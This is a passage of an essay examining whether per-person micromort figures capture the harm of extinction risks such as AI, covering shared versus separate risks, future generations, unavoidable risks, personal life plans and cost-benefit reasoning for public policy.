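Imagine two villages of 1,000 people. In the first, each villager has a separate 10% chance of dying this year. In the second, there is a 10% chance that one event kills all of them.

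| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per person | 100,000 micromorts | 100,000 micromorts |
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Actual number of deaths | Usually between 81 and 119 | 0 or 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Less than 1 in 10^45 | 90% |
| Chance that everybody dies | 1 in 10^1,000 | 10% |

The first village will have a terrible year, but about 900 people will live through it. They can bring up the orphans and take over the empty farms. If the risk continues, the early deaths will help them reduce it, much as engineers have used counts of road deaths to make cars safer. They can also insure each other, with the survivors paying the families of the dead. The second village can do none of this, because either everyone will survive, which is most likely and leaves no deaths to learn from, or everyone will die.

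Micromorts can't distinguish the villages because they measure only a person's own chance of dying. Over a long enough period, everybody's chance of dying is 100%. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 21 micromorts per person, and humanity continues because children replace them. A per-person figure counts extinction only as a large number of early deaths and leaves out that no children would replace the dead.

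Even when only deaths are counted, a per-person figure can make a shared risk look trivial. To illustrate how strict a safety standard would have to be, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 0.15 in a million. At that limit, each person faces 0.15 micromorts, about the risk of driving 35 miles in Britain. Most people would reasonably ignore a personal risk that small, but across the whole population it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

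That calculation leaves out future people. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all later generations may be worse than the deaths themselves. The best-known argument for this view, as Shulman and Thornley summarise it, is that a very large number of people could live in the future, that their lives would probably be good, and that a future containing more good lives is better. Many people reject the last step, because somebody who never exists doesn't miss anything. In *The Precipice*, Ord also gives reasons based on the past. Some 10,000 generations have each passed the world on to the next, and he thinks a generation has a special duty not to break the chain, which the number of micromorts also leaves out.

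### Present people's own risk as a reason to act

The best reply is that we can see a reason to reduce the risk without settling these questions. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist wrote his post to make this point, and Shulman and Thornley make the same case for governments, using the public spending calculations described earlier. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025.

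They also think that arguments about future generations justify more sacrifice than voters in a democracy would accept. If extinction is an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice now is worth a minute reduction in the risk. A government that followed this reasoning might cut pensions and medical care to pay for isolated colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would vote it out. Ord disagrees that concern for the future has to lead to such policies, since a moral view can count future people equally and still limit what it demands from people today.

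Shulman and Thornley concede that relying on present people's interests gives governments little reason to build refuges that would help civilisation recover, because refuges do so little for people alive now. A bigger problem is that these interests can also favour taking the risk, as they do in Bostrom's calculation. Someone who calls AI dangerous purely because of their own 100,000 micromorts must also consider the extra years of life AI might give them, but someone who also wants humanity to continue has a further reason not to take the risk.

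### Risks that nobody can decline

A per-person figure doesn't show whether people can avoid the risk. A patient facing the 10 micromorts of an anaesthetic can ask whether the operation is necessary, and a nervous driver can take the train, but nobody can decline the risk from AI. Häggström, who is 58, writes that whether he lives to 65 depends more on Dario Amodei than on almost anyone else.

One person can't do much to reduce the risk, either. Suppose somebody spends a career on AI safety and lowers a 10% risk of extinction by one part in a million. Their own risk falls by 0.1 micromorts, about the average American's risk of dying in a road accident in an eight-hour period. Across 8.1 billion people, the same work prevents 810 expected deaths. The work does far more to protect other people than to protect the person doing it. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist accepted this and compared it to working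 on climate change, which people don't do out of self-interest.

Nostalgebraist argued that the 41% shouldn't motivate anyone. People who die young are more likely than others to have been killed by a bus and less likely to have died of Alzheimer's disease, but this is no reason for a young person to care more about buses. Counting only deaths before 2052 makes sense for someone who doesn't value being alive after that date. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist answered that an early death is a greater loss, because if he avoids a bus today he probably has another 60 years, whereas if he escapes Alzheimer's, something else will kill him soon afterwards.

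Life expectancy reflects both points, though he hadn't calculated it. If a catastrophe would shorten his life by about 40 years, a 3.7% risk lowers his life expectancy by roughly a year and a half. This is a serious loss, about a fifth of what Spiegelhalter gives for smoking 20 cigarettes a day, but it is less dramatic than "my most likely reason to die young".

An unavoidable risk can still affect a person's plans. The forum essay *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* compares worry about AI with the climate worries some young people mention when asked about having children, and warns that an apocalyptic mood is bad for planning and mental health. For many estimates, the arithmetic supports its advice. A 10% risk over ten years is a hazard of about 1% a year, which reduces the value of saving for later about as much as a one-point cut in the interest rate. That might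 justify saving slightly less, but hardly giving up on a pension or a family. A 70% risk within three years, the most extreme estimate mentioned earlier, is a hazard of 40% a year, and few long-term plans would make sense to somebody who believed it.

### Votes and public spending

Only collective decisions could change the risk substantially, and a per-person figure can inform them even when it is very uncertain. Suppose a policy costs each person $100 and removes 1% of the extinction risk over the next ten years. At $10 per micromort, it is worth the money if it removes at least 10 micromorts, so the risk before the policy must be at least 1,000 micromorts, or 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly to 2100, comes to about 510 micromorts per decade, which is too low. The domain experts' estimate comes to about 4,100 and Hinton's to 100,000, both high enough. A voter deciding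 on this policy therefore has to judge whether the superforecasters are right, but can ignore the 24-fold gap between the experts and Hinton.

The 1% is at least as hard to estimate as the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They argue that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their readers asked whether policies should also have to work well if the danger is high. The question is fair, because weak evidence doesn't show that the risk is low, and a government that does nothing also takes a risk.

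Another reader pointed out that people who estimate AI risk often leave unclear what they assume about efforts to prevent the catastrophe. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will go on reducing each risk about as much as they do now, and suspect that this overstates the danger. Statements like Hinton's rarely include any such assumption. If someone arrives at 10% by assuming stricter laws, and a government then treats 10% as tolerable and decides against those laws, the estimate will be too low.
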